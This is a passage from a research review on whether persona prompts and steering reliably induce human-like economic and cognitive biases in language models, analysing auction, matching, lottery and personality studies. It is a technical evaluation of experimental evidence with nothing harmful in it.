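If every bias profile triggered the same generic stereotype, the profiles should have much the same effect inside the model. Chen and colleagues can't test this with risk aversion alone. Huang and colleagues studied four families of biases, and their classifiers distinguished prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that discouraged it with 97.8% average accuracy. But each classifier compared two prompts within one family, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the families differ. The prompts also differed in wording, for example in describing mental shortcuts as giving "reasonable answers" or "systematic errors", and a classifier could simply detect the wording.

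Gupta and colleagues provide better evidence from the seven biases they induced with cues in five small models. They compared the biases' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

The similarity depended heavily on the model. Cosines for four of the biases were between 0.72 and 0.85 in Qwen, but averaged 0.32 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.07 in Llama. Even biases that look alike could differ internally. The directions for adopting a user's suggested answer and for sticking to a falsely attributed earlier answer had a cosine of −0.25 in Llama and 0.40 in Gemma.

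Gupta and colleagues also combined the other biases into one general direction and used it to predict when a model would follow a cue. In both Llama and Qwen, each bias's own direction predicted this better in every case. This is fair evidence against a single internal "bias" direction in these models. It doesn't mean the biases are independent, since removing one bias's direction also weakened the other biases.

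These biases came from cues in the question, so profiles might have different effects. Still, training a model to follow instructions may make it more sensitive to both misleading cues and profiles. In four of the five model families, the versions without this training almost never followed the cues. Llama followed them 11 times before the training and about 5,950 times after it.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment on generosity shows how to test profiles directly. They built a steering direction from the 655 features and applied it with no profile in the prompt. In a game where an investor decides how much money to entrust to someone else, steering toward generosity raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and steering toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. As an invariance test, they applied the same steering to three numerical reasoning puzzles, and the answers hardly changed.

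The features may represent a preference for equal shares more closely than generosity. When one player offers a split and the other can reject it, steering toward generosity also raised the smallest offer the model would accept, whereas a generous person might be expected to accept less. Still, steering affected other social decisions but not the puzzles, as expected for a structured trait. Researchers could run the same test with loss-averse and herding profiles, and check whether the features that change λ also change how often the model copies the crowd.

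## Risk attitudes and preference scores in auctions, lotteries and bargaining

A risk-aversion prompt made Gemma choose a $7 million project over an equally risky $12 million one, but that result came from one question put to one small model. Auctions allow a stricter invariance test, because economists can prove that in some of them a bidder's attitude to risk should not affect the bid. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran this test on four models in *Engineering Simplicity*, and a risk-averse profile still lowered their bids. In other studies, researchers have written preferences into profiles as numbers, or fitted numbers to the choices that profiles produce. Those profiles often moved choices in the right direction, but much less reliably by the right amount.

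### Why a cautious bidder should still bid honestly

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder who is considering bids of $25, $30 and $35.

| Highest rival bid | Bid $25 | Bid $30 | Bid $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | gains $10 | gains $10 | gains $10 |
| $27 | gains nothing | gains $3 | gains $3 |
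| $33 | gains nothing | gains nothing | loses $3 |

The honest bid of $30 does at least as well as the others in every row. A bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what the winner pays, so bidding lower only risks missing a chance to buy for less than $30, and bidding higher only risks paying more than that. Attitudes to risk matter when an agent must accept a worse result in one case to get a better one in another. Bidding $30 involves no such trade-off, so risk-averse, loss-averse and risk-seeking bidders should all do it.

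### What the risk profiles did to the bids

In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, three bidders each had a private value between $0 and $49. The models, all old now, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. The profiles defined a risk attitude through a coin toss for $10 or nothing. The risk-averse agent would pay only $4 for the toss, the risk-neutral one $5 and the risk-seeking one $6. These profiles are well written because they give an exact preference without mentioning auctions.

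| Profile | Average bid minus value | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | $3.20 |
| Risk-averse | −$4.71 | $4.71 |
| Risk-neutral | −$1.82 | $2.57 |
| Risk-seeking | +$8.40 for Claude, smaller changes for the others | $3.49 |

The two no-profile figures come from slightly different sets of auctions. Under the risk-averse profile, the average error is the same size as the average shortfall, so practically every bid was at or below the bidder's value. The errors grew in all four models. A stricter test that treated each model as a single observation didn't confirm the increase, but such a test has little power with four models.

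The risk-seeking profile seems to have barely changed the average error, because Claude's errors grew while the other models' errors shrank. Claude's errors must have averaged at least $8.40. If each model supplied a quarter of the bids, the other three averaged at most about $1.85, compared with about $3.60 without a profile. The profile probably made them bid higher too, which brought their low bids closer to the honest ones. An agent can therefore score better on this test because two errors cancel out.

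The models also wrote a short plan before each bid. The risk-averse profile raised the share of plans that mentioned risk from 29% to 99%, though some of the increase may just come from plans repeating the profile's wording.

### Could the models have misread the auction?

The models bid too low even without a profile, and they often planned to keep a "profit margin". Keeping a margin makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids. Perhaps the models misunderstood the rules and applied risk aversion in a way that would be correct for a first-price auction.

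The theory of first-price auctions counts against this. Let a gain of x dollars have a value of x^a, with a below 1 for a risk-averse agent. An agent that values the coin toss at $4 has a = 0.76. If its two rivals bid in proportion to their values, its chance of winning with a bid b is proportional to b². With an item worth v, it therefore maximizes

(v − b)^a × b²,

which gives b = 2v/(2 + a). For an item worth $30, the risk-neutral agent should bid $20, the risk-averse one about $21.80 and the risk-seeking one about $17.90. The cautious agent bids more because it gives up some profit for a better chance of winning.

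Structured risk aversion would have raised first-price bids and left second-price bids unchanged. The risk-averse profile had the opposite effect on the models, which seem to have followed a simpler rule that caution means a lower number. Even without these profiles, GPT-4o responded little to the payment rule. It stated a plan to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price ones.

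Zhu and colleagues could test this further by combining the risk-averse profile with an explanation of the rules. When the models had no profile, telling them that a bid determines "IF you win, not WHAT you pay" cut their average error from $3.20 to $1.95. If the explanation also removed the effect of the risk-averse profile, misunderstanding of the rules would be the more likely cause.

Newer models may pass this test. Without a profile, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of three cents, but Zhu and colleagues report no results for them with risk profiles. Accurate bidding can still depend on wording, since Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70 when the experimenters reworded the payment rule as a "price to win".

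### Cautious rankings of schools

Zhu and colleagues ran a second invariance test with deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching students to schools. Each student ranks the schools and applies to their first choice. In this experiment each school had one place, so it provisionally kept the applicant with the highest priority and rejected the others, who then applied to their next choices. A school could replace the student it was keeping if one with higher priority applied later, and places became final only when the rejections stopped.

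Suppose a student prefers school Y to school X but has the lowest priority at Y. Listing Y first doesn't hurt the student's chances at X, because if Y rejects the student, X will consider the application on priority alone, as if the student had listed X first. Listing X first wouldn't help and could lose the student a place at Y. Honest ranking is therefore best for any attitude to risk.

Four simulated students each ranked four schools, so each ranking contained six pairs. Without a profile, the models put 4.2% of pairs in the wrong order, or about one pair in every four rankings. Under the risk-averse profile, the error rate was 18.8%, or slightly more than one pair per ranking. A structured risk attitude would not have changed the error rate.

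The mistake resembles a sensible strategy under the "Boston mechanism", an older procedure in which places could fill up while another school was considering a student. A cautious applicant therefore had reason to put a safer school first. The simulated students also saw which schools were popular, which may have encouraged them to avoid competition. If the profile produced a cautious stereotype, the errors should mostly involve moving popular schools down the list, but the paper doesn't break the errors down this way.

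The risk-neutral and risk-seeking profiles also made the rankings worse, but by less. Some of the decline may therefore come from mentioning risk at all, or from the distraction of an irrelevant coin toss. A placebo profile of similar length would help separate these explanations.

### Getting the direction right

A seller in a second-price auction can set a reserve price, below which the item stays unsold, and this choice should depend on the seller's attitude to risk. With one buyer, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, a risk-neutral seller should set a reserve of $50. A risk-averse seller should set a lower reserve, because that makes a sale more likely. For a seller who would pay $4 for the coin toss, the same formula for risk aversion gives a reserve of about $43.

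In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4o and two Claude models set reserve prices for 60 rounds. A risk-seeking instruction raised the prices, as it should. A risk-averse instruction produced about the same prices as no instruction, perhaps because the models already priced low. Without an instruction, their reserves averaged between 16 and 23. A risk-neutral seller would have maximized profit with a reserve of about 42 or 63, depending on which of two sets of buyers the seller faced.

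The correct direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instruction told the risk-seeking seller to prioritize "higher-risk reservation prices". In a second task, where the models ordered stock before knowing demand, the instructions said outright to "over-order" or "under-order". The models could follow these instructions without working out what a risk attitude implies.

Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small models a standard 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. Aggressive prompts raised the score in every model and cautious prompts lowered it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a plain prompt, 44.6 with an aggressive one and 15.9 with a cautious one. But a stereotype could easily produce these scores, because a model only has to pick the boldest or the safest answer. One question,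 for instance, offers a choice between a sure $1,000 and three gambles, up to a 5% chance of $100,000.

This question also shows why an average score isn't the same as risk neutrality, though Wang and colleagues treat the two as the same. The 5% gamble is worth $5,000 on average, twice as much as either of the other two. A risk-neutral person would therefore choose it and get the highest score for risk-taking.

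### Getting the size right

In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested whether profiles change λ when a model compares lotteries. They used two small models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. Each profile gave an occupation, hobbies and financial habits. An accountant who preferred government bonds avoided risk with both gains and losses, while an entrepreneur who enjoyed skydiving and cryptocurrencies sought it with both. For each lottery, the models accepted or refused a series of sure amounts, and the point where they switched measured how much they valued the lottery.

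Liu and colleagues then trained the models further on pairs of statements, such as one about the thrill of risky bets and one about preferring safer options. The training favored the statement that matched the profile.

| Assigned type | Expected λ | Llama, before → after training | OLMo, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks risk with gains and losses | low | 0.42 → 0.16 | 1.03 → 0.98 |
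| Seeks risk with gains, avoids it with losses | high | 0.53 → 0.74 | 1.05 → 1.07 |
| Avoids risk with gains, seeks it with losses | low | 0.31 → 0.13 | 1.03 → 1.01 |
| Avoids risk with gains and losses | high | 0.32 → 0.55 | 1.03 → 1.09 |

With the profile alone, λ hardly varied across types in OLMo. In Llama, the cautious type had a lower λ than the type that always sought risk, the reverse of what theory predicts. After training, λ was higher for both loss-avoiding types than for both loss-seeking types in each model. This is encouraging because the training used statements about risk and the test used lotteries. The λ values were still far from human ones. Llama's highest was 0.74, which would mean that it weighted losses less than gains even when playing someone careful about losses.

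However, these values of λ may not measure loss aversion. According to the printed equations, Liu and colleagues set the dollar amount at which the model switched equal to the lottery's subjective value, without converting that value back into dollars. The conversion would cancel λ out of any lottery that has only losses. Because it is missing, λ scales the prediction, and a higher β (the exponent for losses) needs a lower λ to fit the same answers. In all eight comparisons of a model before and after training, λ and β moved in opposite directions. The theory predicts this for these types, but the missing conversion would also produce it. Testing the models on coin tosses that mix a gain and a loss would avoid this problem.

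The same models readily used stereotypes when the question was simpler. When asked to classify people from descriptions that didn't state a risk attitude, Llama called 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men risk-averse. It also put less of the women's money into shares. But in the lotteries, its average λ was about 0.5 for both women and men. A stereotype can therefore be strong when a model describes a person and disappear when the model has to compare amounts and probabilities.

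Wang and colleagues showed their models up to 40 choices that followed a target formula for risk preference, then tested them on new lotteries. More examples did not bring the models' choices closer to the formula. Training on such choices worked much better. For a target with λ = 2.25, the better of two training methods matched 85 to 93% of the target's choices, where the maximum possible was about 95% because the target chose partly at random. But none of the prompts stated the target's λ, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can follow a stated value.

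### A risk scale with three plateaus

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, tested eight profile texts in a foraging game with Llama-3.3-70B. An agent chooses a location from 1 to 9. Location x pays x² points, but going further raises the chance that a predator attacks, which costs 10 points. The agent isn't told the chance of an attack and has to learn it over 120 rounds. Okada and colleagues model the value of a location as

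V(x) × (x²)^θ − (1 − V(x)) × 10^θ,

where V(x) is the agent's current estimate of the chance of staying safe. At θ = 1 this is the average payoff, so the agent is risk-neutral. Lower values mean risk aversion and higher ones risk-seeking, and the fit allows values from 0 to 1.5. Without a profile, the average was 0.65, compared with 0.74 for people.

| What the profile says, in brief | Fitted θ |
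|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; intends to take the safe option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; leans toward the safer option | 0.00 |
| The best choice has the highest average payoff; weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| Takes the bolder option only when it pays off on balance | 0.57 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; leans toward the bolder option | 1.40 |
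| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; leans toward the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Intends to go for the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 |

Okada and colleagues report that θ rose with the strength of the profile across five texts, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the five values were 0.00, 0.00, 0.70, 1.40 and 1.46, closer to three plateaus than a gradual dose-response. Under the two openly risk-averse profiles, every agent stayed at location 1 in every round, a clear case of action collapse. Any profile that leaned toward the bolder option brought θ close to the maximum, even when it endorsed only moderate risks.

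Under all six of the other profiles, agents adjusted to the danger, going further when the less dangerous of two predators was present. This is some evidence that the biases are structured.

After dropping the two profiles that caused the collapse, Okada and colleagues used the text with θ = 0.33 as their "averse" profile. This text is an instruction to choose the highest average payoff, which describes risk neutrality and should give θ = 1. But in the main experiment, agents with this text earned 7.7 points per round when playing alone, compared with 11.6 for agents with no profile. The "averse" label is a reasonable description of the agents' behavior, but anyone who reused the text to create a payoff-maximizing agent would get a risk-averse one.

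The profiles may have changed more than risk-taking. The fitted learning rate was about 0.9 under the "averse" and "neutral" profiles but 0.45 under the "risky" one. Okada and colleagues rejected profiles based on broad personality traits partly because those changed the learning parameters. But in their pilot, the average learning rate varied less across the personality profiles (0.59 to 1.00) than across the profiles they chose (0.10 to 0.73). Some of this variation isn't meaningful, because the choices of an agent that never leaves location 1 give no information about how it learns.

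### Reproducing the differences between people

Runs of one model tend to share its default attitude to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found risk aversion in every model it tested, though the strength of the aversion varied. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared six models on three tasks, and five of them kept almost the same order across the tasks, from most cautious to boldest. A simulation could get some variety by mixing models, but there is no reason to expect the mixture to match a human population.

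In Okada and colleagues' game, the standard deviation of θ was 0.19 among agents without a profile and 0.33 among people. The researchers wanted partners with different attitudes, so they gave a quarter of 800 agents the "averse" profile, a quarter the "neutral" one and half the "risky" one. When they refitted θ with the paired rounds included, the standard deviation was 0.50 for the agents and 0.35 for people. With profiles, the agents varied more than people did, and 29% of them were at the maximum θ, compared with 5% of people. When playing alone, the three groups had average locations of 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2, and each group varied fairly little. A different mix of profiles would change the overall spread but still produce clusters.

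Wider differences in risk-taking did not make the agents interact like people. Paired agents moved toward each other's choices, as human partners do. Unlike people, though, they showed no detectable response to their partner's latest move.

The reserve prices set by Feng and colleagues' simulated sellers also varied too little. Without a risk instruction, their standard deviation was between 8 and 12 for the models and 23 for people, although each agent had a real participant's age, gender and field of study. Risk instructions changed the prices, but they still varied less than people's. Showing each agent a real person's prices from the first 30 rounds and asking it to continue in the same way worked better. This halved the average distance between the agent's later prices and that person's, from 0.62 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1.

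### Real people's scores as profiles

In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) tried to reproduce human variety by giving each of 1,000 agents the scores of a real American. The scores came from a paid survey that measured 21 preferences and biases, including altruism, risk aversion, dislike of having less than others, and overconfidence. The profile listed either all 21 scores or only six. The prompt also included the mean (0) and standard deviation (1) of each score, and the person's age, gender, country and score on a short reasoning test.

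The agents played the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to divide 100 coins and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones.

Kitadai and colleagues compared the agents with human players using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers in one distribution would have to move to match another. The table shows these distances multiplied by 100. Lower values mean a closer match to human players, but the values for proposers and responders aren't comparable.

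| Model and role | No profile | 6 scores | 21 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o, responder | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, responder | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, responder | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The better version of the profile cut the distance by 58 to 69% for responders but only 14 to 33% for proposers. Without a profile, responders accepted almost any offer above 20 coins, but with the scores, acceptance rose more gradually with the size of the offer, as it does among people. For proposers, the scores sometimes only moved the most common offer. Gemini, for example, offered 40 coins almost every time without a profile, and its offers clustered sharply at 50 with either set of scores.

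The no-profile proposers were unlikely to match the human spread because all 1,000 received the same prompt at a temperature of zero, so their answers should have been nearly identical. Any text that differed between agents could have added variety. Kitadai and colleagues also didn't test the demographic details without the scores, so the age, gender and reasoning results may have caused part of the improvement.

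Two distributions can also match even when individual agents make the wrong choices. For example, the overall acceptance rates could look the same if the agents that strongly disliked having less accepted low offers and the generous ones rejected them. The survey scores and the human game results came from different people, so Kitadai and colleagues couldn't compare an agent with the person it represented.

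The researchers could still check whether the scores had the effects that theory predicts. They could raise an agent's score for disliking having less than the other player from −1 to +1, with everything else fixed, and see whether its lowest acceptable offer rises. Changing its overprecision score, which concerns certainty about its own beliefs, should make no difference to a responder who can already see the offer. Shuffling each score separately among the 1,000 agents would show whether the combinations found in real people matter, or whether any varied set of numbers would bring the results as close to the human data.

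## Personality profiles: do described traits carry over into biased decisions?

A profile can also work indirectly, by describing a personality and letting the model infer how such a person would decide. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) summarizes links that psychologists have found between personality and bias in people, such as neuroticism with stronger loss aversion and openness with weaker anchoring. If a model shows a bias that its profile never mentions, it can't simply be following an instruction, as the overconfident and herding traders may have been.

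The Big Five model describes personality with five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and unstable moods). The HEXACO model has six: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

Personality profiles reliably change how models describe themselves, but their effect on decisions varies by task. In some tasks the profile barely affects decisions, while in others it has a much stronger effect than personality has in people.

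### Self-descriptions and behavior

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 instruction-trained models, all now old, ranging from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They also did tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and how honestly they judged their own knowledge.

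Without a profile, the questionnaires predicted behavior poorly. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its associations in the human direction.

Han and colleagues then tried two profiles. In people, agreeableness goes with more sycophancy, and self-regulation with less risk-taking. The researchers took three prompting strategies from earlier work and used three sets of adjectives with each:

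- "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate."
- An instruction to respond in a way that matches the description "I'm agreeable, supportive, compassionate."
- An instruction to adopt that identity and stay strictly in accordance with it.

The self-regulation profiles used words such as "disciplined", "focused" and "goal-oriented". For each strategy, a logistic regression used a model's answers to predict whether the profile was present. The table gives the range of coefficients across the three strategies.

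| Profile | Trait the model reports | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | Sycophancy: −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | Risk-taking: −0.14 to 0.20 |

A coefficient of 4 means that when reported agreeableness is one standard deviation higher, the odds that the profile was present are about 55 times as high (e⁴). With a coefficient of 0.1, they are only 1.1 times as high. The coefficients for reported traits were all significant, those for sycophancy were significant in some cases, and those for risk-taking were never significant.

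The profiles also affected other traits. The self-regulation profile showed up even more clearly in reported conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8), which makes sense because "disciplined" and "organized" describe a conscientious person. Han and colleagues conclude that the profile reduced openness because openness had a negative coefficient. But the regression included all six trait scores, so the coefficient shows only that openness was low relative to the other scores.

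### Were the tasks a fair test?

The risk task was a card game with 32 face-down cards. Each good card added points, and a bad card deducted points and ended the game. The model had to choose in advance how many cards to turn over. Its goal, given in the prompt, was to maximize total points.

That goal gives the game a best answer. Suppose there are 30 good cards worth 10 points each and 2 bad cards that cost 100 points each. After j good cards, another card raises the expected score only if

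(30 − j) × 10 > 2 × 100,

which means that j is below 10. The player should therefore turn over 10 cards, however disciplined they are. A goal-oriented character would have good reason to choose that number, so a profile that changes nothing could be working correctly. Naming a number in advance also removes the temptation to turn just one more card, which is where self-control should matter. Han and colleagues could check how far the models were from the best number. If they missed it by a wide margin with and without the profile, that would be better evidence that the discipline in the profile did not carry over.

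The sycophancy task is a fairer test. The model gave a yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user who preferred the opposite answer. The dilemmas had no objectively correct answer, so an agreeable character could switch to the user's answer.

Another objection is that personality predicts behavior only modestly in people too. Suppose agreeableness has a correlation of 0.20 with sycophancy in people, and the agreeable profile raises agreeableness by two standard deviations. Sycophancy should then rise by about 0.4 standard deviations. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the regression coefficient is roughly the difference between their averages in standard deviations, so a model that matched people would have a coefficient of about 0.4, or about 0.2 if the correlation were 0.10.

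The reported range for sycophancy, from −0.05 to 0.32, is compatible with either a weak human-like link or no link. The contrast with a coefficient of 4 looks large mainly because the questionnaire covers traits that the profile has just described. For risk-taking, the human pattern predicts a negative coefficient, and the results fell on both sides of zero.

Some of the same researchers returned to the problem in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), using two risk games and two questionnaires. They steered the activations of four small open models instead of using profiles, so exactly the same change was present during the questionnaires and the games. They took some steering directions from personality descriptions and others from the model's choices in a game.

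The personality directions changed questionnaire scores clearly more than random directions did in 31 of 40 cases, but changed choices in the games in none. The directions derived from the model's own choices changed choices in the games in all 16 cases and had little effect on the questionnaires, so the games can detect changes in risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues report that the methods ranked in a similar order with prompts, so the gap between questionnaires and games probably isn't specific to steering.

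However, a direction taken from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. These models may not have a general attitude to risk that a personality profile could change. This is compatible with the stable rankings in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, because those rankings compared different models with each other.

Directions taken from task instructions, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible, affected how models played the games and answered the questionnaires. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues, such as a push toward larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on the games remained. By combining two directions, they could also make a model describe itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. A questionnaire is therefore a poor way to check whether a profile has induced a bias.

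### From personality to decision biases

He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, measured biases in decisions directly. They gave four models, all now old, a profile for each Big Five trait and asked them thousands of questions about college admissions, purchases, investments and similar choices. Two of the eight biases they tested, the sunk cost fallacy and judging students' mathematical ability by gender, hardly appeared.

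The table compares some of the other results with the human findings that He and Liu cite. Each cell gives the percentages without and with a profile.

- The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one owns it. It is the gap between the price an owner asks and the price a buyer offers, as a percentage of a neutral valuation.
- Anchoring is the difference in a student's chance of admission after the previous applicant was successful or unsuccessful.
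- Default preference is how much more often the model chooses an option when the question presents it as the default than it chooses the alternatives.
- Risk-taking is the share of risky choices when the question has neutral wording.

| Profile and measure | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotic: endowment effect | higher | 4.3 → 79.0 | 23.1 → 63.2 | 91.2 → 119.0 | 39.8 → 120.0 |
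| Neurotic: anchoring | higher | 11.2 → 9.7 | 0.8 → 4.1 | −24.3 → −22.7 | 5.9 → 84.0 |
| Conscientious: anchoring | lower | 11.2 → 10.1 | 0.8 → 1.1 | −24.3 → −20.2 | 5.9 → 37.1 |
| Neurotic: default preference | higher | 13.4 → 2.1 | −10.1 → 10.8 | −32.0 → −29.9 | −0.4 → −16.8 |
| Open: default preference | lower | 13.4 → −10.8 | −10.1 → −14.2 | −32.0 → −28.6 | −0.4 → −17.8 |
| Extraverted: risk-taking | higher | 1.5 → 59.4 | 18.5 → 60.9 | 9.7 → 84.0 | 0.0 → 17.2 |
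| Open: risk-taking | higher | 1.5 → 60.1 | 18.5 → 60.3 | 9.7 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 55.1 |
| Conscientious: risk-taking | lower | 1.5 → 0.0 | 18.5 → 0.0 | 9.7 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The endowment effect is the best sign that personality carries over into a bias. Economists often explain this effect by loss aversion, since selling something means losing it. The neurotic profile raised the effect in all four models, and its ratio of selling price to buying price was higher than any other profile's.

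But the prices themselves fit that explanation less well. Owners who dread losing what they have should ask for more, yet the neurotic profile raised the asking price only in GPT-4o and lowered it in the other three models. It cut the price that buyers offered in all four, by 46 to 92%. The models may have portrayed an anxious person who is reluctant to spend money rather than one who clings to possessions. With an agreeable profile, GPT-4o asked an average price of zero for things it supposedly owned, such as luxury vacations and rare books, which looks like a caricature of generosity.

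The profiles shifted risk-taking in the same directions as the traits do in people, but the shifts were far larger than a modest correlation would produce. If a trait had a correlation of 0.20 with a choice that half of people make, about 60% of those high in the trait would make it, compared with 40% of the rest. The four models took the risk 55 to 100% of the time under the open profile and never under the agreeable, conscientious or neurotic profiles. Those three profiles describe quite different personalities, but they all produced the same refusal, as would be expected if the models were applying a stereotype of a careful person.

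This kind of action collapse can also look like a reduction in bias. He and Liu's score for risk aversion is the change in risky choices when the wording emphasizes losses. Llama 3 70B always chose the risky option under the open profile and never chose it under the conscientious one, whatever the wording. Both profiles therefore score zero, and He and Liu count both as reducing the bias.

Something similar happened with the framing of admissions questions. With no profile, GPT-4o admitted 44% of students when asked whether to admit them and 50% when asked whether to reject them. With any of the five profiles, it admitted between 1% and 4% under either wording. The framing effect nearly disappeared, but GPT-4o also rejected almost every student. Even the agreeable profile produced this drop in admissions, so the cause was probably the presence of a profile, or some other change in the prompt,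 rather than a particular trait.

Anchoring shows no consistent pattern across the models. Under the neurotic profile, Llama 3 8B admitted 89% of students after a successful applicant and 5% after an unsuccessful one, but the same profile slightly reduced anchoring in GPT-4o.

He and Liu also tested reversed traits, but some of those results can't be right. GPT-4o's endowment effect was 4.3% without a profile, so no profile could reduce its size by more than 4.3 points, yet the paper reports reductions of up to 178 points.

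### What a pattern of correlations can test

When a trait moves in the requested direction, the model may just be repeating the profile. *The Illusion of Debiasing* therefore sets the six HEXACO traits independently and measures how the 15 pairs of traits correlate in the questionnaire answers. If the model only repeats the profile, a conscientious profile will raise conscientiousness and nothing else, and all 15 correlations will be near zero. If the model has a stereotype of a good person, the same profile will also make it more honest, patient and sociable, and these desirable traits will all correlate positively. People show a less uniform pattern, with some traits closely related and others hardly at all.

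A match with the pattern found in people would therefore be evidence that the model is neither echoing the profile nor applying a single stereotype. But as with correlations between induced biases, a model could match that pattern just because it has learned which traits tend to go together.

The comparison uses three models. The 15 correlations in DeepSeek-V3.2 correlated with the human ones at 0.43, while those in Llama-3.1-8B did so at only 0.06. The correlations in GPT-4o-mini matched the human sign for 69% of pairs, close to the 72% agreement between two groups of people.

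Two groups of 100 people matched at only 0.56, which the paper treats as the highest score a model could be expected to reach. But chance variation in both groups lowers that score, whereas a model is compared with only one human group. If the model's correlations had little noise, a model with exactly the right pattern would score roughly √0.56, or 0.75. DeepSeek is therefore further from people than a maximum of 0.56 suggests.

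A second analysis targets one trait at a time and divides the change in each other trait by the change in the targeted one. For example, if a profile meant to raise honesty raises it by 2 standard deviations and agreeableness by 1, the ratio for agreeableness is 0.5. The paper compares these ratios with how the traits are related in 25,914 people. When profiles lowered a trait, the other traits changed in a partly human pattern, with a cosine similarity of about 0.55 in all three models. When profiles raised a trait, the similarity was between −0.29 and 0.

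One possible reason is that models have little room to move upward. Han and colleagues found that instruction-trained models already describe themselves as more open and agreeable, and less neurotic, than versions without that training. In Llama, the highly conscientious profile raised conscientiousness by only 0.008 standard deviations, so the analysis excluded that case. Dividing by small changes can exaggerate the differences from people, but a check without that division showed the same contrast between raising and lowering traits.

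The human figures also describe differences between people, not what happens when someone changes. Even if organized people are somewhat more honest on average, a person who becomes more organized won't necessarily become more honest. So a model could fail this comparison and still respond sensibly to the profile.

### Does a kinder personality remove bias, or move it?

*The Illusion of Debiasing* also tests whether desirable traits make a model fairer. The biases here are social stereotypes, not errors in financial decisions. In one test, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a ride, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The score is

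100 × (share of wrong answers) × (2s − 1),

where s is the share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype. A model that is wrong 40% of the time, and follows the stereotype in three quarters of those errors, scores 20.

None of the 12 profiles reduced these scores consistently. Without a profile, GPT-4o-mini scored 0 on gender and race but 70 on physical appearance. A profile low in honesty-humility raised Llama's scores for physical appearance and social class to 100. That profile describes flattery, greed and self-importance but doesn't mention any social group, so the prejudiced answers are an off-target effect, even if they are part of how the model plays an unpleasant character.

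The evidence that bias moves from one group to another is weaker. It comes from a test in which models continued sentences about different groups, and a program scored how positive the text was. In GPT-4o-mini, some profiles narrowed the gap between racial groups, and others widened the gap between religions. But only a small minority of the 144 changes were statistically distinguishable from zero, and chance alone would produce about seven. When a language model scored a sample of the text instead, it and the program agreed on whether a gap had grown or shrunk only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. These results support the conclusion that personality profiles don't reliably reduce bias, but not the paper's stronger claim that they redistribute it.

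In He and Liu's data, the conscientious profile would seem to make GPT-4o more rational if framing were the only bias measured. The profile almost eliminated the framing effect, though only because the model stopped admitting students. It also raised the decoy effect, where adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, from 3.6 to 22.8 points, and the endowment effect from 4 to 56%.

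### What happens when a trait is exaggerated

Strengthening a personality profile to get a stronger bias can also change the rest of the character, as Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) show in *The Personality Trap*. They gave five models 826 sets of simulated answers to a personality questionnaire and asked the models to invent a person who fit each set. They then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for neuroticism, or for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behavior.

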